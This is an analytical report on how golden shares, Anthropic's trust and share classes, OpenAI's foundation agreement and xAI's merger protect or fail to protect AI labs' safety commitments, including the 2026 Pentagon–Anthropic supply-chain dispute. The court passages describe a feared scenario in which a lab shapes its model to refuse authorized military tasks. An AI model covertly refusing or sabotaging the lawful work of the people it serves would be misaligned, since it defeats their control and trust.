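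By 2002 the government had raised the limit on total foreign ownership to 49.5%, and that year ministers agreed to remove it. BAE Systems kept a 15% limit for any one foreign shareholder or group acting together. Its chief executive, any executive chairman and most of its directors must be British. If a foreign investor goes over the 15% limit and won't sell the excess shares, BAE Systems can order their sale and pass on the proceeds.

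The government agreed to similar changes at Rolls-Royce, which makes engines for aircraft and nuclear submarines. Rolls-Royce's *Foreign Shareholding Limit* (2002) announced that the 49.5% limit on foreign shareholding would end and that the required share of British directors would fall from 75% to a simple majority. The special share also protects rules on selling parts of the business. It still existed in November 2025 and carried no ordinary votes, according to Rolls-Royce's *Voting Rights and Capital* (2025).

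A special share can affect a deal even if the government never formally uses it. In 2012, when BAE discussed a merger with EADS, the owner of Airbus, Britain's defense secretary said the government would use its share to veto the deal unless it met certain conditions. The talks collapsed that October, mainly because of German objections.

Neither share gives the government a say in how the company does its work. In the late 2010s, parts in a Rolls-Royce engine for the Boeing 787 wore out much faster than expected, and airlines had to ground aircraft for repairs. In 2017 the company agreed to pay £671 million to settle bribery investigations. Safety regulators and prosecutors dealt with these problems. The special share covers ownership, directors and disposals, so it gave ministers no power over engine tests or payments to sales agents. A lab under the same terms could remain under British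 control and still stop testing its models.

### Portugal Telecom: a veto that lasted four weeks

Portugal's government held 500 special shares in Portugal Telecom, the former state phone company, that gave it a veto over some major decisions. In 2010 the Spanish company Telefónica tried to buy Portugal Telecom's half of the joint venture that controlled Vivo, Brazil's largest mobile operator. Telefónica offered €5.7 billion in May and raised its offer to €7.15 billion by the end of June.

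On June 30, about 74% of the votes at Portugal Telecom's shareholder meeting supported the sale. The government used its special shares to block the sale, arguing that the company needed its Brazilian business. Eight days later, the European Court of Justice ruled that Portugal's special rights in the company violated EU law. The European Commission had brought that case before Telefónica made its offer, so the court was deciding whether Portugal could have the special shares at all and did not review its decision to block this sale.

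Telefónica raised its offer again, to €7.5 billion, and Portugal Telecom accepted on July 28. The government dropped its opposition after Portugal Telecom agreed to invest in Oi, another Brazilian operator. The veto delayed the Vivo sale by four weeks but did not prevent it. It may also have helped raise the price by €350 million, or about 5%.

The investment in Oi turned out badly. The two companies later combined, ran into financial trouble, and sold the Portuguese business to the telecom group Altice in 2015. Portugal had given up its special shares in 2011 as part of an international rescue loan. Even if the veto had been lawful, it could not have made the managers choose a better investment in Brazil.

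### The EU court's test

The European Court of Justice treats golden shares as restrictions on the free movement of capital, because they can discourage investors from other countries. A government can keep one only if it serves an important public interest, such as public security, and goes no further than necessary. Investors must also be able to tell in advance when the government might use its power, and to challenge its decisions in court.

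In *Commission v Belgium* (2002), the European Court of Justice upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies, Distrigaz and the pipeline operator SNTC. The minister could object to a sale or change of use of the pipelines if it threatened the country's energy supply. The companies didn't need permission in advance, the minister had to act within a short deadline and give reasons, and a court could review the decision.

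The same day, in *Commission v France*, the court struck down France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. Investors needed the government's approval before their holdings could pass a tenth, a fifth or a third of the company's shares or votes. The government could also block sales of important subsidiaries. France argued that it needed these powers to secure its oil supply, and the court accepted that aim. But the rules set no criteria for refusing approval, so investors couldn't predict a refusal.

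The court later rejected Britain's golden share in the airport company BAA. But the defense shares survived, probably because EU treaties let member states protect essential security interests in the arms trade.

A golden share in a European lab would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it resembled Belgium's. For example, the government might have 21 days to object to a transfer of model weights, and could object only on the ground that the recipient couldn't protect them. A veto over anything "contrary to safety" would be more like France's. U.S. Steel's list would also be hard to defend under this test, because it includes neither grounds for refusing consent nor a deadline for the president's answer.

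### What a veto can't do

A golden share works best when the company can cause the harm only by doing something specific and visible. U.S. Steel, for example, could not secretly move its headquarters. But Granite City's blast furnaces were already idle when the government intervened in 2025, and the veto over closing the mill didn't require the company to restart them. U.S. Steel announced in December that it would restart one, citing customer demand.

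Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) reports that the golden share also doesn't stop U.S. Steel from moving jobs to non-union plants, one of the union's main fears about the takeover. The union gained some protection against closures without bargaining for it, but only because the government had chosen to put closures on the list.

Lawyers can partly solve this problem by making a failure to act require the government's consent. U.S. Steel, for instance, needs consent to reduce its promised investments, which in effect requires it to spend the money. A lab's charter could similarly forbid it to release a model without 30 days of outside testing. An inspector could check that the testing lasted 30 days, but the lab could still give the testers a weak version of the model or too little computing power to find the model's most dangerous abilities.

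A government can also choose not to use its veto. Trump opposed Nippon Steel's takeover in 2024 and approved it in 2025. Britain gave up its limit on total foreign ownership of BAE, and Portugal accepted the sale of Vivo once it could cite another Brazilian investment. A lab's employees or users generally couldn't sue to force a government to refuse consent, so the commitment would last only as long as the government wanted it to. A lab could instead give special shares to private trustees, as Anthropic has done.

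### Three sample vetoes for a lab

Suppose a lab's charter required a golden shareholder's written consent before the lab could do any of the following, directly or through a merger:

- repeal its safety framework, or remove a test or release condition from it
- give anyone outside the lab, including its owner, a copy of a frontier model's weights
- sell the company, its models or most of its research business

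A veto over repealing the safety framework would stop a new board from deleting the document, but the owner could still dismiss the people who run the tests. A minimum budget, like U.S. Steel's minimum price, would help a little. If the lab had been spending $100 million of its $1 billion annual budget on testing, the charter could require it to keep spending at least 85% of that $100 million, or $85 million a year. But if total spending then grew to $3 billion, the lab could comply while testing fell from 10% of its spending to less than 3%.

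This veto could also block improvements to the lab's framework, because replacing an outdated test means removing a condition. The charter could follow Belgium's approach by letting changes take effect unless the holder objected within 21 days. The holder would need technical staff to judge in that time whether a change improved or weakened the framework.

The veto over transfers of the weights is much clearer, because inspectors can check whether a copy has left the lab's servers. It would need exceptions for cloud companies that run the model for the lab and for customers with secure copies of their own. Its main weakness is that a court could void a transfer but couldn't undo the copying. The lab would need technical controls that prevented any one person from copying the weights alone, so that the golden share's holder had a chance to refuse before the transfer.

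The sale veto would probably be the most reliable of the three. A sale takes months, the buyer's lawyers read the charter, and no serious buyer wants to pay billions for a company it may not legally own. But a buyer could avoid the veto by hiring the staff and licensing the models, as Microsoft did with Inflection. The lab could extend the veto to licenses of its main models, but it couldn't stop its researchers from resigning and joining the buyer.

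The holder could also trade its consent for something unrelated to safety, such as jobs in a particular region. Once it approved a sale, its remaining vetoes would protect the lab only if it had insisted on keeping its share.

### Do golden shares make companies stagnate?

R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that governments with a stake in technology companies put politics ahead of commercial and technical judgment. It was responding partly to proposals for the US government to take stakes in AI labs. R Street blames Deutsche Telekom's slow investment in broadband on the large holding the German government kept after privatizing the company in 1996. It also cites Airbus, where French and German leaders negotiated over which country would lose jobs after serious delays to the A380 airliner.

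Its third example is the French carmaker Renault. In 2015 France spent about $1.3 billion to temporarily raise its stake from 15% to almost 20%. This helped it defeat a board-backed proposal to keep one vote per share. France wanted the double votes that a new law gave long-term shareholders.

These examples are weak evidence about golden shares in the strict sense, because the governments in all three owned ordinary stakes. Germany stood to gain from Deutsche Telekom's profits, which gave it a reason to protect the company from competitors that the holder of a share with no dividends would not have. France had to buy more shares to win at Renault because it had no veto over the change. R Street also acknowledges that Airbus became a successful rival to Boeing.

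U.S. Steel is better evidence for R Street's argument. The government used a veto to keep open a mill that R Street describes as unprofitable, and the company now needs permission to change many of its plans. Labor experts told Bloomberg Law that these limits could make U.S. Steel more cautious about agreeing to higher wages. A lab that needed an official's consent to change its business could lose researchers and customers to faster rivals while it waited.

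*Tools of Statecraft* defends golden shares as more flexible than ordinary CFIUS agreements. A typical agreement forbids certain actions outright, but a company can try to persuade a golden shareholder to allow them. The article adds that companies accept these terms voluntarily, since they can abandon the deal. But flexibility also lets an official favor one company over another, and a struggling lab that needs a buyer may have little choice. The article concedes that golden shares may only rarely be the right solution.

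The number of decisions that need the government's consent probably matters more than the name of the share. The British shares cover ownership, directors and disposals, so Rolls-Royce can design a new engine without asking the special shareholder. U.S. Steel's share also covers prices, pay and suppliers. A lab with only the three sample vetoes could train new models and hire anyone without consent, though it might have to wait 21 days to replace a test.

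R Street also worries that a government could influence what AI models tell people. None of the three vetoes would give the holder formal power over a model's answers. But a lab waiting for approval of a sale might change an answer that embarrassed the government, and people outside the negotiations might not know why.

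## How labs' own share structures protect their commitments

A government that holds a golden share can decline to use its veto, or trade its consent for something unrelated to safety. A lab can instead give special voting rights to private people who have no stake in its profits, so that buyers of its ordinary shares don't gain control of its board. Anthropic has done this with a trust, and OpenAI with a charitable foundation. Elon Musk's xAI had no such body when it became part of SpaceX, his rocket company, in February 2026.

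### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes five classes of common stock. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives the division of votes and board seats from the final prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
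| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of general votes, shared among all holders | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

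General votes cover most matters that go to shareholders, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. The founders' share is enough to decide these votes, so a Gulf fund buying Class A shares on the market couldn't elect a single director, even if it bought all of them.

The founders can keep this power while selling or giving away most of their stock. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and that issuing new shares can't dilute the Class F vote.

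After the offering, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in Class N shares. These shares generally become Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so a bidder that bought both stakes would gain votes. But Class A as a whole would still have only 49.9% of the votes, so the bidder would mainly reduce the voting power of the other Class A holders.

The share structure doesn't remove the influence that business partners have through contracts. Google has agreed to provide another $10 billion of financing, subject to conditions, and several shareholders supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity. Zinner notes that these contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has pressured the company. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's payment commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026. If those payments are spread evenly, Anthropic would pay about $17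 billion during a 90-day delay to a new model, while it waited for the model's revenue. It could now afford such a delay because it kept about $117 billion from the share sales.

### Who could approve a merger

Under Delaware law, the board and then shareholders with a majority of the votes must normally approve a merger. The trust elects most of Anthropic's board and the founders have most of the general votes, so neither could normally sell the company without the other.

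The trust's four-to-three majority on the board is less secure than it appears. If the three other directors supported a merger, they would need only one of the trust's four directors to join them. The trust could remove that director, but only if the trustees learned of the plan in time. One of the trust's seats also requires further approval, so the trust may not be able to fill it alone.

The trust can lose its board majority when one of its seats is vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter in force before the listing, found that one of the trust's four board seats was still vacant in October 2026, after its occupant resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie.

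The founders vote their Class F share as a group. If no majority of them agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left, the other six split evenly over a merger, and holders of 60% of the Class A votes support it. The Class F votes would also go 60% in favor, and the merger would pass the shareholder vote. A bidder that couldn't win over a majority of the founders might therefore still succeed by dividing them, provided the board had approved the deal.

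### Who could repeal the trust

A merger could remove the trust's power, and shareholders might also be able to change the trust itself. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published enough detail to show otherwise. If investors could dismiss the trustees for delaying a profitable model, the trustees might never risk delaying one.

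According to loops's later reading, the charter in force before the listing did not let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of shareholders. Any power to dissolve the trust had to be in the separate trust agreement, which was then private.

Under the earlier arrangement, holders of 85% of the votes could reportedly change or end Anthropic's trust without the trustees' consent, so anyone with more than 15% could have blocked this. The founders each own about 240 million Class A shares. Together, these make up roughly a tenth of all the company's shares and a larger portion of its voting shares, so the founders may have been close to having a veto.

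Under the new structure, the founders can overrule the trust if they have the employees' support, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The employees vote through their Class E shares, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described before the listing as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. An outside bidder can't get these votes by buying stock, since neither Class E nor Class F is for sale to the public. But the founders and employees may be able to remove the trust even if outside investors object. Under an 85% rule, those investors could have blocked the removal if they held enough votes.

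Anthropic's employees could help hold the company to its safety commitments, because many joined for its stated mission and would notice if it stopped testing its models. But they also own stock or options, so a bid at a high price could make many of them rich. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board that had fired him.

Anthropic allows a supermajority to overrule the trustees so that the trust's design can be corrected without their consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the company's outside lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls the trust arrangement novel. Nobody knew how trustees with no financial stake would behave when they controlled a valuable company. Anthropic planned for the required supermajority to rise as the trust gained power.

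Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks the trust is more workable if investors can override it. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, describes a paper Fried wrote with Idan Reiter before the listing, when investors still had this power. Fried expects trustees who can be dismissed to push the company "in a certain direction" but to back off if investors strongly object. That makes the lab easier to finance, but the trust would then be weakest when a safety measure was most expensive, which is when a lab has the most reason to abandon the measure.

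### When fewer than three founders remain

The Class F share ends if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their jointly owned company for 90 days in a row. Class A shareholders would then fill the three board seats that the founders used to fill, and an outside bidder could compete for them.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board would then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. This is a traditional defense against hostile takeovers because shareholders can replace only about a third of the directors each year. If the three seats that shareholders elect were in different groups, a bidder would need three annual elections to win them all, and would still face four directors elected by the trust.

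The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trustees' influence should grow as the founders leave. The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must first notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei. A founder can therefore object informally to a new trustee, but the notice requirement doesn't give her a veto.

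Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone with no commitment to its mission will one day hold the Class T share. Its directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, though these leave them far more discretion than a rule requiring a particular safety test would.

### Whether the trustees will act

Trustees may decide not to intervene even if nobody can dismiss them. Critics can point to how Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main policy on the risks of more capable models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, recounts the changes. Version 2.0 replaced some numerical limits with qualitative ones in October 2024, and the ratings group SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 removed a commitment to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic instead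 published nonbinding goals, along with regular risk reports.

The trust gained its right to elect four directors that same month. Its trustees either agreed with the change or did not stop it. They may have had a respectable reason, since a lab that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. Anthropic's managers now argue that the industry must slow down together. Still, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment without being taken over, while the trust was in place.

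The current policy gives the trustees one direct role in safety. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create most of the risk, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. This gives the trust a veto over some releases, but Anthropic can rewrite the policy, as it did in February.

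Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its four trustees in October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was vacant. The trustees have more experience running institutions than testing AI models, and would need good technical advice to challenge the lab's researchers. But a trustee's hardest job may be to resist a determined chief executive, and people with established reputations elsewhere have less to lose by doing so.

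The trust agreement limits who can go to court if the trustees neglect their duty. The company, the voting trustees and the founders' jointly owned company can do so. Other shareholders can sue only if together they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. Before the listing, Reuters reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, at which 10% of the Class A shares could cost about $100 billion. The threshold prevents a corporate raider from buying a small stake and suing at once, but it also shuts out nearly everyone who might sue because the trust was too lenient.

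### What public benefit status adds

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's commercial company. Their directors must balance profit, the interests of people materially affected by the company, and the public benefit stated in its charter. Anthropic's charter gives its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

This gives directors a defense if shareholders complain about profit lost by delaying a model, but it seldom forces directors to delay one. A court will generally accept a balance struck by informed directors without a conflict of interest, unless no reasonable person would have approved it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so people harmed by a model can't. In a listed company, the shareholders suing need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's $83 offer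 price, $2 million would have bought about 24,000 shares. A suit against Anthropic's directors over the balance is therefore far cheaper to bring than one to enforce the trust agreement, but it would be much harder to win.

A company can also change its stated purpose or stop being a public benefit corporation. Since 2020, Delaware has let such companies convert to ordinary corporations by the same majority vote as other charter changes, unless the charter requires more. Anthropic's 2021 charter referred to "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions used different wording (Willison, 2026). The revision had little practical effect because both wordings are too general to help a board decide how long to test a model.

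### OpenAI's foundation and two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later raised money through a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and gave investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the company. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that the foundation can appoint and remove every director, regardless of the size of its stake.

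The restructuring needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based. State attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court if a charity's assets are used for private gain. Both officials agreed not to object, on conditions that dealt directly with safety:

- The foundation keeps its power over the company's board.
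- On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' returns.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require stronger safeguards. It can also halt a model's release even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chairman can't sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings as an observer.
- The company must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

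This review of an ownership change bound a lab to safety commitments, which no published CFIUS agreement has done. The reviewers' authority came from charity law. OpenAI's founders had written the safe development of AI into the nonprofit's purpose, so officials protecting that purpose could ask about safety without identifying a foreign threat or a risk to national security. They also had leverage, because investors wanted the restructuring and a lawsuit by either state could have delayed it for years.

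The second condition is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation. Suppose a month of further testing would cost OpenAI $2 billion in sales. OpenAI's directors are supposed to ignore that loss when they make a safety decision, whereas Anthropic's directors could weigh a similar loss against the risk from the model. OpenAI's directors may still disagree about whether the extra tests would serve the mission.

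The attorneys general enforce these terms, and California's terms are in a memorandum signed by its attorney general and OpenAI. A user or employee who thought OpenAI had broken the terms could complain to either attorney general's office but would probably have no right to sue. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued over its move away from its nonprofit origins, and a federal jury ruled against him in May 2026.

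Some terms will be easier to enforce than others. An attorney general can readily check who appoints the directors and whether the committee's chairman is also on the company's board. Showing that the committee should have stopped a release is much harder, because the terms give it the power to intervene without saying when it must. Under OpenAI's procedures, the chief executive or a designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release. If the committee then does not intervene, OpenAI may have complied with every term.

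The committee's independence is also limited because most of the foundation's directors sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have made the foundation mainly a grantmaker. But she doubts that people who serve on both boards can easily ignore "the potential for profits". Fried makes a similar criticism and adds that Sam Altman, the chief executive, chose the current board.

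OpenAI has taken some steps to separate the foundation's board from the company's. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's meetings without a vote. The attorneys general had given OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors who were not also on the company's board, and this requirement seems to have affected who was appointed.

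OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. A listing would not by itself end the foundation's powers, and new investors would know about those powers when they bought shares. But the terms could lower the share price. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI had trouble listing at a reasonable valuation, it might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. The attorneys general would then be negotiating with a company that employs many people in California, and the officials who agreed to the original terms may have left office.

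### xAI and SpaceX

xAI's public benefit status did not last long enough to matter in a sale. Musk incorporated the company in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025, from state records, that xAI had given up this status by May 2024. The company had not announced the change, so for more than a year outsiders could easily have believed that it still had a legal duty to consider the public.

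In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI in a share exchange. Musk, an American citizen, controlled both companies, so CFIUS had no reason to review the merger as a foreign takeover. No foundation or independent trust had a vote, and no state attorney general was protecting a charitable purpose. The parties didn't have to show any regulator that the combined company would keep xAI's safety commitments.

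xAI's safety commitments were already weak. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025, but the draft covered only models that xAI had not begun to develop. xAI promised a revised version within three months and missed the deadline. In July it released a new model, Grok 4, without the safety report that leading labs usually publish. The finished framework came out in August and included some measurable limits, such as a target for xAI's models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, including those about making biological weapons.

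The merger left the framework in place but gave SpaceX the power to have it rewritten. Later that month, The Verge reported complaints by former employees that xAI was neglecting safety. Their accounts are evidence about the company's culture more than about the merger, because Musk was in charge both before and after it. The delays and missing report in 2025 also came before the merger.

Since January 2026, California law has set a minimum by requiring large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. This duty still applies if the developer changes owner. But a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so SpaceX could lower xAI's standards if it disclosed the change.

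### Three kinds of pressure

The structures differ most in how they would affect a hostile bid, an agreed sale, or a change of mind by the people already in charge.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid | The founders and the trust elect the whole board | The foundation appoints the whole board | Musk's control of SpaceX is the main barrier |
| Friendly sale | Normally needs the founders' votes and at least one director elected by the trust | Needs a board chosen by the foundation, with notice to the attorneys general | Went ahead in 2026 with no independent body to protect safety |
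| Change of mind by insiders | Founders and employees can reportedly overrule the trust | The safety committee can halt a release, and the states can enforce its right to do so | California requires publication of the change |

Anthropic and OpenAI are well protected against a hostile bid. OpenAI's board refused one in February 2025, when a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of the company. Because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, Musk's group couldn't bypass the board by offering investors a high price for their shares, as Broadcom tried to do at Qualcomm.

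A friendly sale is more dangerous than a hostile takeover because the holders of the special shares may want it. If Anthropic's founders and trustees agreed to sell the whole company, the buyer could insist on removing both special shares. Anthropic would then become a subsidiary, as DeepMind did. The trustees would have to demand protections before the sale, while they could still refuse it.

Ben & Jerry's got such protections when Unilever bought it in 2000. Unilever agreed to an independent board that chose its own members and could override the parent to protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement lasted two decades without a major public dispute. In 2021 the independent directors said Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever objected, faced boycotts and lawsuits, and in 2022 gave the licensee permanent rights to sell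 the ice cream there. Unilever later split off its whole ice cream business.

Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors caused the result they had tried to prevent. The case also shows that a negotiated safeguard can last much longer than SoftBank's five-year promises about Arm. The safeguard's weakness was that Unilever still controlled enough of the business to make its own deal with the licensee. A lab's independent directors would be similarly vulnerable if they controlled the safety policy but the new owner could license the models to another company that didn't follow it.

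Insiders who change their minds are the hardest to restrain, because they don't need to buy anything. OpenAI is the only one of the three labs whose safety oversight depends on an agreement with officials outside the company. But its history shows that a formal power may achieve little if the staff oppose its use. The nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023, and he returned four days later after nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Most of the directors who had voted to fire him lost their seats.

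An independent review found that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, so the episode did not directly test a safety veto. It does show that the employees could have moved much of the lab's expertise to another company without a merger vote.

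## When the government itself wants the safeguards changed

A government can press a lab to drop a safety commitment without buying a single share. The structures at Anthropic and OpenAI offer limited protection against this, because they mainly determine who chooses the board. The government's own tools may offer even less. The argument for this has three premises:

- National security agreements, proxy agreements and golden shares give their power to the executive branch, meaning the president and the departments the president directs.
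- The executive branch protects a safety policy only while it values that policy.
- The executive branch's aims change.

If all of this is true, a commitment that depends on these tools will last only until officials stop wanting it.

### How much power the executive branch has

The executive branch holds most of the power. CFIUS, DCSA and the officials who exercise U.S. Steel's golden share all answer to the president. Courts can stop officials from going too far, but they seldom have grounds to make officials enforce a clause. Congress also has trouble forcing officials to act. In 2024 it passed a law to make ByteDance sell TikTok's American business, but President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing it.

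The main exception among the labs is OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who don't work for the president.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tests whether officials will respect a lab's safeguards when those safeguards block something they want to do. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

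According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see how the military used its models. The limits hadn't stopped DCSA from giving the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In fall 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to accept a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons without human control. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law doesn't address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei offered to help the department move to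 another supplier if it disagreed.

The department held that elected leaders and their appointees, not suppliers, should decide how the military uses its tools. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed in December that the department call the company in real time to request exceptions. A commander who needed an exception during an attack might not have time to call.

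On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the department would be treating Claude as both a danger to the military and essential to it.

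Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Yet on March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael told Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

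### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because the department had relied on two laws. The older law covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system. The newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers similar risks from "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American company with no hostile intent.

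Judge Rita Lin, in California, heard the case under the older law. She suspended the government's actions in March, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had violated the company's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond before acting.

The government's case rested on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't access a model once the military had it, and that the department and its cloud suppliers tested each new model before using it. Michael had also written that the risk grew when Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which Lin took as direct evidence of retaliation.

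Lin set aside the designation under the older law, the order to contractors, and other agencies' steps to carry out the president's order. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that the Pentagon planned to finish phasing out Anthropic's products by September 30. A week after the judgment, Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The designation under the 2018 law was still in force.

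In April the D.C. Circuit, which was hearing the challenge to that designation, refused to suspend it while the case continued, partly because the country was in an active military conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Case*, an entry in a database of civil rights litigation. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorized tasks, as quoted in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

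This reasoning is stronger than the memo's claim about disabling Claude in mid-operation. A lab influences a model's refusals during training, before any customer receives the model, and the customer's tests might miss a refusal that occurs only in rare situations. But the same fear could apply to any lab that trains its models to refuse some requests. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

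Supporters of the Pentagon make a broader argument about who should be in charge. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that the military can't plan with confidence if the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over lawful uses of it.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic warns that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take it, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases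 since 2018. In the California case, the government's appeal against the March order was also still open in October, according to Clearinghouse.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the military, but it can't stop a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to run its payroll.

### What the dispute shows about the tools

The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for about two years before it decided it could no longer work with them. Nobody had bought Anthropic in that time, and no foreign investor was involved. This supports the premise that officials protect a policy only while they value it.

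The limits survived because they were in Anthropic's own terms, so the Pentagon couldn't remove them without the company's consent. They would have been less secure if Anthropic had relied on a national security agreement to enforce them. The Pentagon often helps monitor such agreements, and it could have pressed for an amendment or stopped enforcing the limits.

Refusing the Pentagon's terms was expensive for Anthropic. The company told the court that the government's actions, if they stood in full, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation. A lab with less money, or with a new owner less committed to the limits, might have accepted the terms.

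### GPT-5.6: pressure for more caution

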